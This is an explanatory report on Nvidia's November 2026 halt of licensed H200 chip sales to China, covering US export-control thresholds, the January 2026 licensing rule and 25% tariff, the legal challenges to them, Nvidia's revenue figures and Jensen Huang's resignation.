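# Nvidia's halt of H200 chip sales to China in November 2026 and the 25% tariff arrangement

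## Nvidia's chips and US export controls before the deal

On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, interim chief executive of the US chip designer Nvidia, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper data-centre chips to China, including the H200. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips there in the quarter ending 25 October, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. Under the arrangement for these sales, the US government collected a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the United States. Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent.

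These sales were an exception to the US government's policy, since 2022, of trying to keep the fastest AI chips out of China. Nvidia responded to the early rounds of rules by designing chips that just met the limits. Because of this history, a chip two generations behind Nvidia's newest still needed a licence in 2026, and the government had already tried once to take a share of the sales revenue.

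### What the chips do

Nvidia's data-centre chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many small calculations at the same time. Companies use them to train AI models and to run them. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, over repeated passes through a large body of data. Running a model, or inference, applies the finished weights to a user's request. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so the obvious measure of a chip is how many calculations it completes per second.

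A chip's fast arithmetic is of little use if its memory can't supply data quickly enough. A language model's weights are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory beside the processor. In the simplest setup, the chip has to read all the weights to produce each new word fragment. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes and the chip reads 4 terabytes a second, it can give a single user at most about 57 fragments a second, however fast its arithmetic. Operators get more total output from each read by serving many users at once, and arithmetic speed then matters more. Training also depends more on arithmetic speed.

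Links between chips matter because the largest models need thousands of chips working on one training run. The chips split the calculation and exchange partial results at every step, and each sits idle while it waits for results from the others. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing to US regulators, warns investors that the US government may also restrict fast networking equipment to stop buyers from assembling large clusters for training frontier models.

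This report refers to three generations of Nvidia chips, which are, from oldest to newest, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. Nvidia was bringing Rubin into full production by August 2026. The H200 is a late Hopper chip. The H20 is also a Hopper chip, but Nvidia sharply reduced its arithmetic speed so that it could sell the chip in China.

US export rules measure that speed as total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers in each operation. The H20 performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368. The table's figures for the other chips are calculated the same way from Nvidia's published speeds, with rounding.

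| Chip | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 (Hopper, for China) | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H200 (Hopper) | about 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | up to 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,800 GB/s |
| Rubin | about 140,000 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 3,600 GB/s |

The H20 has about 15% of the H200's total processing performance (TPP) but 83% of its memory bandwidth, and its links are just as fast. This makes it poor for training models but fairly good for running them. A rule based only on TPP doesn't account for how well the chip runs models.

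### Licences and thresholds

An export licence is government permission to send a controlled product to a given buyer or country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules for AI chips and issues the licences. It consults the Departments of Defense, State and Energy on applications, and can refuse them, approve them, or approve them with conditions on quantity, inspection or use. BIS applied a presumption of denial to exports to China of chips above the main threshold. A January 2026 rule relaxed that presumption for the H200.

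Whether a chip needs a licence depends on its specifications. A designer can calculate a chip's TPP before making it, which makes the rules predictable but also allows the designer to aim just below the threshold. BIS can act more quickly by notifying a company in writing that a named product now requires a licence, without first publishing a general rule.

Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* lists four parameters that the China controls address: TPP, "performance density" (TPP divided by the area of the chip), the bandwidth of links between chips, and memory bandwidth. The US government added density in 2023 and memory bandwidth in 2025, each time after Nvidia had designed chips that met the existing limits.

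### From the first controls to the H20

The US government first wrote to Nvidia in August 2022, requiring licences to send its A100 and H100 chips to China, Hong Kong, Macau or Russia. In October 2022, BIS published a general rule that required a licence if a chip's processing performance reached 4,800 and its links to other chips ran at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 met both conditions, with a processing performance of 4,992 and links that ran at 600 gigabytes a second.

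The controls applied only to chips that met both the computing and link-speed thresholds, so Nvidia needed to get below only one. It slowed the links to 400 gigabytes a second, left computing performance largely unchanged, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. Fortune (2024) describes the sequence that followed, in which Nvidia responded to controls with compliant chips and the US then tightened the controls.

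BIS tightened the controls in October 2023. It dropped the link-speed condition, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to trigger the licence requirement. It added the density test to stop buyers from getting the same power out of many smaller chips. It also extended the requirement to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. Nvidia's *2024 Annual Report* lists the A800, the H800 and the RTX 4090, a video game card, among the products above the new thresholds. On 23 October the government told Nvidia that the requirement applied immediately to its main data-centre chips.

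The controls quickly affected sales. China had once supplied as much as a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to Fortune. Nvidia reported that this share fell from 19% in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to 14% in the following year, and to a mid-single-digit percentage in that year's final quarter.

By February 2024 Nvidia had begun shipping replacements that needed no licence, Kress, then chief financial officer, told analysts, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. The most important of these became the H20, which fell just below the lower tier of the 2023 rule. Chips in that tier, which sat below the main threshold, needed a licence or at least advance notice to the government. The tier covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20's TPP of 2,368 was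 too low for the first test, and its density of about 2.9 was too low for the second.

The 2023 thresholds did not limit memory bandwidth. The H20 reads its memory at 4.0 terabytes a second, compared with about 3.35 for the H100, which the US had restricted in 2022. Chinese companies could therefore legally buy a chip that was better than the H100 in one respect important for generating text for users.

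### The H20 ban and the 15% agreement

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and five days later that the requirement would last indefinitely. It also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. According to the Nvidia filing that TipRanks reproduced, the government's stated concern was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Fortune (2025) reported that rival chipmaker AMD lost sales of its MI308 under the same restriction. The requirement was in effect a ban until the government granted licences, and SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia faces $5.5B sales hit from new constraints on H20 chip exports* (2025) called the product line "essentially useless".

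Nvidia expected a charge of $5.5 billion for chips in stock and supplies it had committed to buy, but eventually booked $4.5 billion. For the quarter that ended on 27 April, Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales before the new requirement, more than a tenth of its $44.1 billion in revenue. It could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20 chips because the government allowed no grace period. It also lost about $8 billion in planned orders for the following quarter, according to VectorShift's summary of the May 2025 earnings call. These figures cannot be added to find a total loss, because the charge measures the cost of stock and commitments while the others measure revenue, partly on the same chips.

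The US government reversed itself within months and began licensing H20 exports. Nvidia's annual report dates the first licences to August 2025, while Fortune (2025) put them in July. In August the Trump administration also announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain AI chips to approved Chinese buyers and would give the US government 15% of the proceeds. The later 25% arrangement also tied permission to export to a payment, but the money came from a tariff on imports instead of a share of revenue.

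Calling the arrangement an "agreement" overstates what existed on paper. Kress told investors that August that "to date the USG [US government] has not published a regulation codifying such requirement." In its May 2026 filing, Nvidia still described the 15% as an expectation that officials had expressed and reported no regulation behind it.

The lack of customers mattered more than the missing regulation. In August 2025 Kress thought that H20 revenue might reach $5 billion in the next quarter if geopolitical issues receded. It came to about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of the November call. Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) records total revenue of $57 billion for that quarter. Over the whole fiscal year Nvidia took in roughly $60 million under the H20 licences, 15 per cent of which is $9 million.

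After US lawmakers proposed mandatory features in exported chips, the Chinese government publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities. Nvidia denied that it did, but wrote in its annual report that the episode discouraged customers. On 15 September 2025, China's antitrust regulators published a preliminary finding that Nvidia, by offering China degraded products as US controls required, had discriminated against Chinese customers and broken the terms on which China had approved its purchase of the networking company Mellanox.

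### Nvidia's revenue from China

Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2026 covers almost all of calendar 2025. In fiscal 2022, the last full year before the controls, customers with billing addresses in China, including Hong Kong, accounted for $7.1 billion, or 26% of Nvidia's revenue. That amount fell to $5.8 billion in fiscal 2023, then rose to $10.3 billion in fiscal 2024 and $17.1 billion in fiscal 2025, when it was 13% of the total, as Voronoi (2025) calculated. Through the first two rounds of controls, Nvidia's revenue from China more than doubled, but its share of total revenue halved because sales elsewhere grew much faster.

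Nvidia's China revenue fell in dollar terms when the H20 was banned. Nvidia now counts revenue by the location of a customer's headquarters, which gives $25.0 billion for China in fiscal 2025 and $19.7 billion in fiscal 2026, a drop from 19% of revenue to 9%. Its earlier method gave $17.1 billion for fiscal 2025, so the two series are not directly comparable. Both cover all Nvidia products, including gaming and workstation chips below the export-control thresholds, which continued to be sold in China. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's sales to China were $2.8 billion in the quarter to July 2025, when it shipped no H20s to Chinese customers, compared with $3.7 billion a year earlier.

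Nvidia's sales of advanced AI chips in China fell almost to zero. "We went from 95% market share to 0%," Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told an investor event in October 2025 (3DTested, 2025). Huang was campaigning against the controls at the time, and his figure leaves out a small volume of licensed H20 sales. Those sales brought in $50 million in a quarter, compared with $4.6 billion in part of one quarter that spring.

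## How the 25% arrangement worked

President Trump announced the 25% arrangement on social media in December 2025, and his administration put it into effect in January 2026 through two legal texts. A BIS rule made H200 sales to China eligible for a license if the chips were shipped from the United States, but it did not mention a payment. A presidential proclamation that does not mention China put a 25% tariff on the same chips when they entered the United States.

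### The announcement and who agreed to it

Trump wrote in his post of 8 December, which investingLive reproduced, that Nvidia could ship H200s to "approved customers in China, and other Countries" and that "$25%" would go to the United States. A White House official told Reuters that Trump meant 25%, according to The Standard's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China Trump says*. The same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and other chipmakers. Trump excluded Blackwell and Rubin chips and did not say how many H200s Nvidia could sell.

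Albergotti (2025) reported in the Semafor article *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* that some White House officials thought the existing controls had more or less failed. China had told its companies to stop buying the H20, which gave Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, room to grow. The officials hoped the H200 was powerful enough for Beijing to let it in.

Accounts differ on who made the deal. A Reuters report that AsiaOne published on 18 November 2026 calls it an agreement "negotiated by Washington and Beijing", but also describes months of lobbying by Huang. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) credits Huang and Trump with brokering it.

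Evidence from December 2025 suggests that Trump made the decision himself. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) describes weeks of deliberation with his advisers. Trump wrote that he had "informed" Chinese President Xi Jinping, who "responded positively". A positive response is weaker than a promise to admit the chips, and Beijing later restricted their import. Trump and Xi may have reached a private understanding around their summit earlier that autumn, but the US government issued both January texts alone, and neither contains a Chinese commitment. Nvidia publicly welcomed the decision and took on specific obligations when it applied for licences under the new rule.

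### What the BIS rule required

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 falls below both limits, while Nvidia's Blackwell B200 exceeds both. Officials can still refuse applications under case-by-case review. The bureau expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year.

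Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, argued in a bureau press release that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The rule focused more on protecting US customers' supply. Nvidia had to certify that exports to China would not delay US orders for any of its advanced chips, or use manufacturing capacity that would otherwise go to similar or better chips for US users.

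Taken literally, the second promise is hard to keep. According to *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026), TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, uses the same production processes for the H200 as for Blackwell and Rubin. When factories are full, an extra H200 for China can therefore take the place of a newer chip for an American buyer.

The rule also capped volume. The total processing performance (TPP) of a product exported to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of the total shipped to customers for use in the United States, counted from the product's launch to the date of the licence application. Since every H200 has the same TPP, one could be exported to China for every two shipped for US use. A chip designed only for Chinese buyers, as the H20 was, could not be exported at all under this formula.

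Other conditions concerned the buyer:

- The chips could not go to military, military-intelligence or weapons users, and those users could not rent time on them either.
- The buyer had to describe its physical security and how it screened its own customers.
- If the buyer rented out computing power, Nvidia had to give BIS a list of intended remote users in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, or with parent companies there.
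- A buyer that rented out computing power could not pass model weights trained on the chips to users missing from the licence application, unless BIS agreed.

For a Chinese cloud company, the third condition could mean handing much of its customer list to a US agency.

Finally, an independent laboratory had to test every shipment before it left the United States. The laboratory had to be headquartered in the country and have no financial stake in the sale. It had to confirm that computing speed, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity did not exceed the declared figures, and it could do so by testing a sample from each batch. In December a White House official had spoken of a "security review" by US officials, but the rule assigned the testing to private laboratories and listed only performance measurements.

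The new policy applied only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Shipments to China from anywhere else still faced the presumption of denial, according to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), so Nvidia had no realistic way to send H200s directly from Taiwan. The presumption also still applied to Chinese companies' data centres in other countries.

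### What the tariff covered

Trump signed Proclamation 11002 on 14 January under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows a president to "adjust the imports" of a product if the Commerce Department finds that those imports threaten national security. The Secretary of Commerce had delivered that finding on 22 December, two weeks after Trump announced the 25% payment. According to the proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs.

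The Secretary recommended an immediate 25% tariff on "a very narrow category" of chips and broad semiconductor tariffs after trade negotiations. The annex printed with the proclamation (Federal Register, 2026) defines that category by two narrow performance ranges. The H200 falls within the first range, and the second evidently describes AMD's MI325X, the other chip the White House named as an example.

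| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for case-by-case licence review | below 21,000 | below 6,500 |
| First tariff range | 14,000 to 17,500 | 4,500 to 5,000 |
| Second tariff range | 20,800 to 21,100 | 5,800 to 6,200 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 |

The proclamation exempts chips for US data centres, repairs, research, startups, consumer products, industry and the public sector, plus any other use that the Secretary decides will strengthen the US technology supply chain. In *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, the law firm White & Case summarises this as a tariff on chips "not intended for use in the United States".

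However, the exemptions may not cover every chip for use in the US. The annex defines a US data centre as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work. An H200 bound for a smaller facility would be subject to the tariff unless it qualified under another exemption.

Importers who re-export goods can normally reclaim the duty, a refund known as drawback. Proclamation 11002 rules out drawback, which would otherwise have let Nvidia recover most of the money once the chips left for China. Companies can also defer duty by holding goods in a supervised site called a foreign trade zone. But the BIS rule requires testing in the "customs territory" of the United States, which excludes these zones for duty purposes, so the chips had to clear customs before reaching the laboratory.

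### From Taiwan to a Chinese buyer

Suppose Tencent, the Chinese internet company, orders H200s. Nvidia applies to BIS for a licence that names Tencent, and attaches its own certifications and Tencent's security and screening procedures. BIS and the other departments review the application. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and after assembly they are shipped to the United States. The importer declares their value and pays a 25% tariff on it, because resale to China fits none of the exemptions. The laboratory tests a sample and Nvidia files the certificate with BIS. The chips then leave for China, where Tencent still needs the Chinese government's permission to import them.

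The stop in the United States adds nothing to the chips, and a laboratory in Taiwan could measure their speed just as well. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (March 2026) cited media reporting that it was "widely accepted" that the US-based review existed so the government could collect its 25%.

US law likely explains this detour. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees in connection with applications for export licences, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but Section 232 allows duties on imports. The earlier plan to take 15% of H20 sales had no such legal basis.

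Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in December 2026 that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had considered the government's 15% share of H20 sales illegal and that Nvidia had used a workaround for the H200 (EconoTimes, *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal*, 2026). Meeks is a critic of the deal, and this is his account of Teter's view. Even if it is accurate, it does not show what Teter thought of the tariff that replaced the 15% share.

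### The duty in dollars

John Vinh, an analyst at the investment bank KeyBanc, estimated that China could buy 1.5 million H200s a year for about $30 billion, or about $20,000 a chip, Moneywise reported in May 2026. At that price, 1,000 chips are worth $20 million and the 25% duty on them is $5 million.

A 25% duty on Nvidia's $2.4 billion of Hopper sales to China in the quarter to 25 October would be $600 million. That is far more than a 15% share of its small licensed H20 sales would have raised.

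The $600 million figure assumes that every chip passed through the United States and that the value declared at customs equalled Nvidia's revenue. Neither is certain. Customs law normally starts from the price the importer paid, which can be lower than the price the final customer pays. If Nvidia declared $12,000 for a chip it sold for $20,000, the duty would be $3,000, or 15% of the sale. The true amount could also be higher, because duty is due when a chip enters the country, so the government could have collected it on chips Nvidia had not yet sold. Only customs records could show how much the government collected.

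Without the actual contract prices, it is also unclear who bore the cost. The importer owes the duty, but Nvidia could try to recover it through the price. On a $20,000 chip with $5,000 of duty, Nvidia would keep $15,000 if it absorbed the full charge, and the buyer would pay $25,000 if Nvidia passed it all on. Nvidia had warned that it might not be able to "pass along all or any" of the 15% charge on the H20, and Dong presumes the same applied to the 25%. She also thinks Chinese companies would almost certainly have paid the extra to get the chips.

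The sums could have become much larger. The US ceiling on initial sales allowed roughly $15 billion to $20 billion of revenue, according to Moneywise. A 25% duty on that would have been about $3.75 billion to $5 billion. In a January 2026 letter published by Rep. Amo's office, House Democrats argued that this income would tempt the government to approve more chips than was good for national security.

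### Whether the charge is legal

The government defends the 25% charge as an ordinary import tariff. Nvidia pays it when chips enter the United States, under a law unrelated to export licences. The tariff would not apply to an H200 made in the United States and sold to China, but it might apply to one imported for some domestic uses.

Dong, who works for Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, answers that the government has only changed where it collects the money, from the licensing office to customs. The Export Control Reform Act bars any fee "in connection with" a licence application. The Congressional Research Service says this wording arguably also covers a fee charged under a different law. In March 2026 it found no court decisions interpreting the ban on fees, so it is hard to predict how a court would rule.

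The constitutional objection is based on the Export Clause, which forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a US state. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has extended this ban beyond taxes on the goods themselves, striking down taxes on shipping documents and marine insurance for exports because both are part of the process of exporting. But it allowed a general income tax on a company that mainly exported, because that tax did not single out exports.

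The 25% tariff looks closer to the taxes that the Court rejected. The chips enter the United States only because the BIS rule requires it, and they leave again after testing. The government also cannot easily defend the charge as payment for a service, because it rises with the value of the chips rather than the cost of handling them.

The detour may even have strengthened this objection. The government could argue that the H20s were never exported from a US state, because they went to China from abroad. Dong notes that it cannot argue this for the H200s, which leave from US soil.

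Critics also doubt that Section 232 covers the tariff. The proclamation describes dependence on foreign chips as a problem, yet it exempts most of the chips that Americans use and mainly taxes chips that the government itself requires to pass through the United States. Supporters can reply that the tariff encourages companies to make chips for export in the United States, and that there is precedent for it. In 1976 the Supreme Court allowed a president to charge import fees under Section 232. In February 2026, when the court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law, it noted that Section 232 does authorise duties.

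Courts have deferred to presidents on Section 232 since the 1976 case, and Trump's recent tariffs under the law have faced few significant challenges, according to WITA, a trade policy association. A challenge to the tariff power itself would therefore be difficult. The Export Clause is a more serious threat to the arrangement, because neither the president nor Congress can override it and the Supreme Court looks at how a tax works in practice.

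Someone would first have to sue, and Nvidia has little reason to, because the government could respond to a defeat by refusing the licences. Dong argues that many others could sue, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers, and US buyers who face longer waits. They would have to show that the licences harmed them and that the government would not have granted the licences without the payment. Dong relies on Trump's own remarks for the second point. The Congressional Research Service, however, considers it uncertain who would have the right to sue.

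Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware on 14 January, the day Trump signed the proclamation (Montgomery, 2026, *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China*). They sought company records about the payments and did not ask the court to cancel the arrangement, so a win would not decide whether the tariff is legal.

A bill in Congress, H.R. 6875, would generally require congressional approval for each licence to sell certain chips to China. On 12 November 2026, the senior Democrats on the Senate Finance and House Ways and Means committees opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia (Law360, *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*). In early December, Meeks accused Nvidia and Trump of violating constitutional limits on export fees (Shilov, 2026, *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions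 on GPU export fees*). He is due to become chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and has promised to continue its Nvidia inquiry (ABC News, 2026, *‘This is only the beginning’*).

### Approvals and first shipments in 2026

By late January Nvidia was reportedly increasing H200 production for Chinese customers. The US government eventually approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company could buy up to 100,000 chips. At $20,000 a chip, the maximum purchases by all ten would total $20 billion, the top of Moneywise's range for initial sales.

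The approvals did not quickly lead to deliveries. In May, Huang joined Trump's delegation to Beijing at the last minute, which many observers saw as an attempt to get sales moving. Moneywise reported that week that no H200s had yet shipped to Chinese buyers.

On 14 July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin reported that Kessler's "very small quantity" covered both Hong Kong and the mainland, in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

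Sales grew only after China began issuing import permits case by case. In August, James reported the first deliveries under those permits, to ByteDance and Tencent. Most of the $2.4 billion in Hopper sales for the quarter ending 25 October therefore probably came in its last two or three months, more than six months after the BIS rule took effect.

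## What Nvidia announced on 17 November 2026

Nvidia had probably been delivering H200s in quantity for only two or three months when it reported that deliveries had ended. On the 17 November earnings call, Kress said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter to 25 October. She said Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter included no such sales, and that "we are no longer shipping" the products to China.

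Kress did not explain why Nvidia had stopped or say whether the halt would be permanent, according to the Reuters report that AsiaOne published. Reuters paraphrased her as saying there were no current plans for further shipments, which does not rule out a restart.

Her sentence gave no date for the halt either. Huang had resigned on 12 November, and the US government had issued new chip export rules on 16 November, but neither event can have triggered the halt if Nvidia sent its last H200s to China in October.

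Kress's English wording described only what Nvidia was doing at the time, but some news reports made it sound like a promise. The headline of CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) uses the future tense, as does the Chinese translation of her words in Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Technopolis News went further and wrote that she was "closing off a contested loophole". Nvidia can stop using the 25% arrangement, but it cannot withdraw the licensing rule and tariff proclamation on which the arrangement rests.

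The statement covered only Hopper data-centre products that need a licence, including the H20 and H200. It did not cover the gaming and workstation chips that Nvidia sells in China without a licence. H200s probably account for nearly all of the $2.4 billion, since licensed H20 sales were only about $60 million in the entire previous fiscal year.

### How large the China sales were

Nvidia reported total revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter, including $107.6 billion from data centres. The licensed sales to China were 2.1% of total revenue and 2.2% of data-centre revenue.

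The sales were also small compared with Nvidia's earlier sales in China. They were about half the $4.6 billion that the H20 brought in during the quarter that ended in April 2025, and their share of Nvidia's total revenue was about a fifth of the H20's share in that quarter.

Kress said on the call that the newer Rubin generation brought in almost $20 billion in its first quarter of volume deliveries, according to the translated transcript in Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026). That is about eight times the licensed China sales.

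Almost all of the fiscal year's licensed sales to China came in the quarter to 26 July. Nvidia shipped its first H200s there that quarter, and they made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*. Data-centre revenue was $89.0 billion, so these sales were below $890 million, and Kessler's July testimony about "minimal exports" suggests that they may have been far below it.

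| Quarter ending | Total revenue | Data-centre revenue | Licensed sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2026 | $81.6 billion | about $75 billion | no H200s |
| 26 July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $89.0 billion | H200s, under $0.9 billion |
| 25 October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $107.6 billion | $2.4 billion of Hopper chips |
| 31 January 2027 (forecast) | $130.0 billion | – | none assumed |

H200 sales to China in the first nine months of the fiscal year were therefore at most $3.3 billion. The US government had approved enough chips for initial sales of roughly $15 billion to $20 billion.

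Nvidia gave only a dollar figure, so the number of chips has to be estimated. At the $20,000 a chip that KeyBanc's analyst assumed, $2.4 billion would buy 120,000 H200s, or 12% of the million that the ten approved companies could order together. Reuters reported that several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. If all ten approved buyers had received that many, the total would be 100,000. The two estimates are close, but the actual price could differ from KeyBanc's assumption, and Nvidia may have sold some of the chips in more expensive systems.

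### Which part of the announcement was new

Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reported that Nvidia had halted H200 sales to China and was still excluding Chinese data-centre revenue from its forecast.

In its previous forecast, in August 2026, Nvidia predicted revenue of $108.0 billion for the quarter to 25 October and wrote that it was already "not assuming any Data Center compute revenue from China". The November outlook, which TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) reproduces, repeats that sentence, so the two written outlooks alone show no change in Nvidia's plans for China.

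Nvidia had also left the H20 out of its forecast in August 2025, Fortune reported at the time.

These forecasts were poor predictors of Nvidia's sales in China. After the August 2025 forecast, H20 sales came to about $50 million, so leaving them out was close to right. After the August 2026 forecast, which also left out China, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips there. Leaving China out kept Nvidia from promising revenue that either government could block. The November forecast alone did not rule out another quarter of large sales, but Kress's remark that shipments had stopped made them unlikely.

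The forecast is only weak evidence of when the shipments ended. It covers the quarter that began on 26 October, three weeks before the call. If Nvidia had delivered many H200s in those weeks, Kress would have known about the revenue, so a forecast of zero could mean that deliveries had already stopped by late October. But the August forecast also assumed zero, and it came a month into the quarter in which Nvidia sold $2.4 billion.

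Nvidia's August forecast excluded China, so sales there increased the amount by which revenue beat the forecast. Revenue exceeded the forecast's midpoint by $7.8 billion, and China sales accounted for just under a third of that. Without them, Nvidia would have reported about $113.4 billion, still above the top of the forecast range at $110.2 billion.

For the quarter to 31 January 2027, Nvidia forecast revenue of $130.0 billion, plus or minus 3%. That margin is $3.9 billion in either direction, more than the previous quarter's licensed sales to China. The forecast looks stronger than it is because the quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13. Quarterly revenue would rise by 12%, but revenue per week would rise by 4%, from about $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion.

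### Huang's resignation and Kress's appointment

Kress had been interim chief executive for five days when she announced the halt. Harvey Jones, the chair of Nvidia's board, opened the call by saying that Huang had voluntarily resigned as president, chief executive and director after the disclosure of personal conduct that did not meet the company's code of conduct, standards and culture. The board accepted the resignation unanimously and announced it on 12 November, the same day senior Democrats in Congress opened their investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia.

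His departure may have been less voluntary than described. A day before the announcement, the technology news site SiliconANGLE reported that the board was preparing to oust him.

According to Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, Huang resigned days after admitting to an affair with a businesswoman who faces allegations of being a Chinese spy. Technopolis News wrote that his departure was due in part to an affair with the head of a company under investigation over the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. Reuters reported that Huang also faced allegations of affairs with two Nvidia employees.

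Wheatley reports that Huang admitted the affair with the businesswoman. The claim that she is a spy is an allegation, and an investigation into a company is not a finding against the company or the person who runs it. Even if all the claims were true, they would not show that the relationship influenced Nvidia's sales to China. The resignation also does not show that the board objected to those sales, because relationships with employees can by themselves break a company's code of conduct.

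Jones said that he and Kress would not answer questions about the background to the resignation or about a continuing investigation, and that the board would provide more information later.

Caixin reported that Huang had said he was willing to return as chief executive and that Jones flatly refused. Jones told investors on the call that the board had no intention of reinstating Huang, and Euronews' *Nvidia beats forecasts and rules out Huang’s return as CEO* (2026) reported the refusal as prominently as the results. The board has hired the recruitment firm Heidrick & Struggles to find a permanent successor and will consider internal and external candidates.

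As a result, Nvidia lost its most prominent advocate of selling chips to China. According to Technopolis News, Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country".

It is less clear that Kress held a different view. Jones credited her with a central role in the company's growth over the previous 13 years, and she remained chief financial officer while serving as interim chief executive. She had also presented Nvidia's H20 sales forecasts to investors while Huang was in charge. Nothing she said on 17 November would prevent her successor from restarting H200 shipments if both governments allowed it.

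### The new board committee

On the morning of the call, Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls, which Technopolis News said would also cover global trade risk. Jones said its members would include some of the independent directors, senior outside advisers and lawyers. The committee would also strengthen Nvidia's communication with all the relevant parts of the US government.

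Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, describes Jones as the first chair in Nvidia's history and quotes him as saying the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

If H200 sales resumed, the committee would give directors a regular way to check the promises that the January licensing rule requires of Nvidia. Those promises, on American supply and on remote users, depend on information from factories, customers and the customers' own clients.

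When Jones introduced the committee, he did not connect it with the halt. The committee is unlikely to have made the decision itself, since Nvidia announced its creation only that morning. The directors who created it may have discussed the China shipments beforehand, but its creation is not evidence that they ordered the halt.

### How investors reacted

Nvidia's shares rose more than 4% in late trading on 17 November, ending a week-long fall that followed the reports about Huang, according to Wheatley. Investors learned about the results, the new forecast, the search for a chief executive and the halt in China within a short time, so the share price cannot show what they thought of the halt alone.

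Wheatley credits the rise to the results and the forecast, both of which beat analysts' expectations:

| | Analysts expected | Nvidia reported or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, quarter to 25 October | $109.1 billion | $115.8 billion |
| Data-centre revenue, same quarter | $101.9 billion | $107.6 billion |
| Adjusted earnings per share, same quarter | $2.48 | $2.68 |
| Revenue, quarter to 31 January | $125.1 billion | $130.0 billion |

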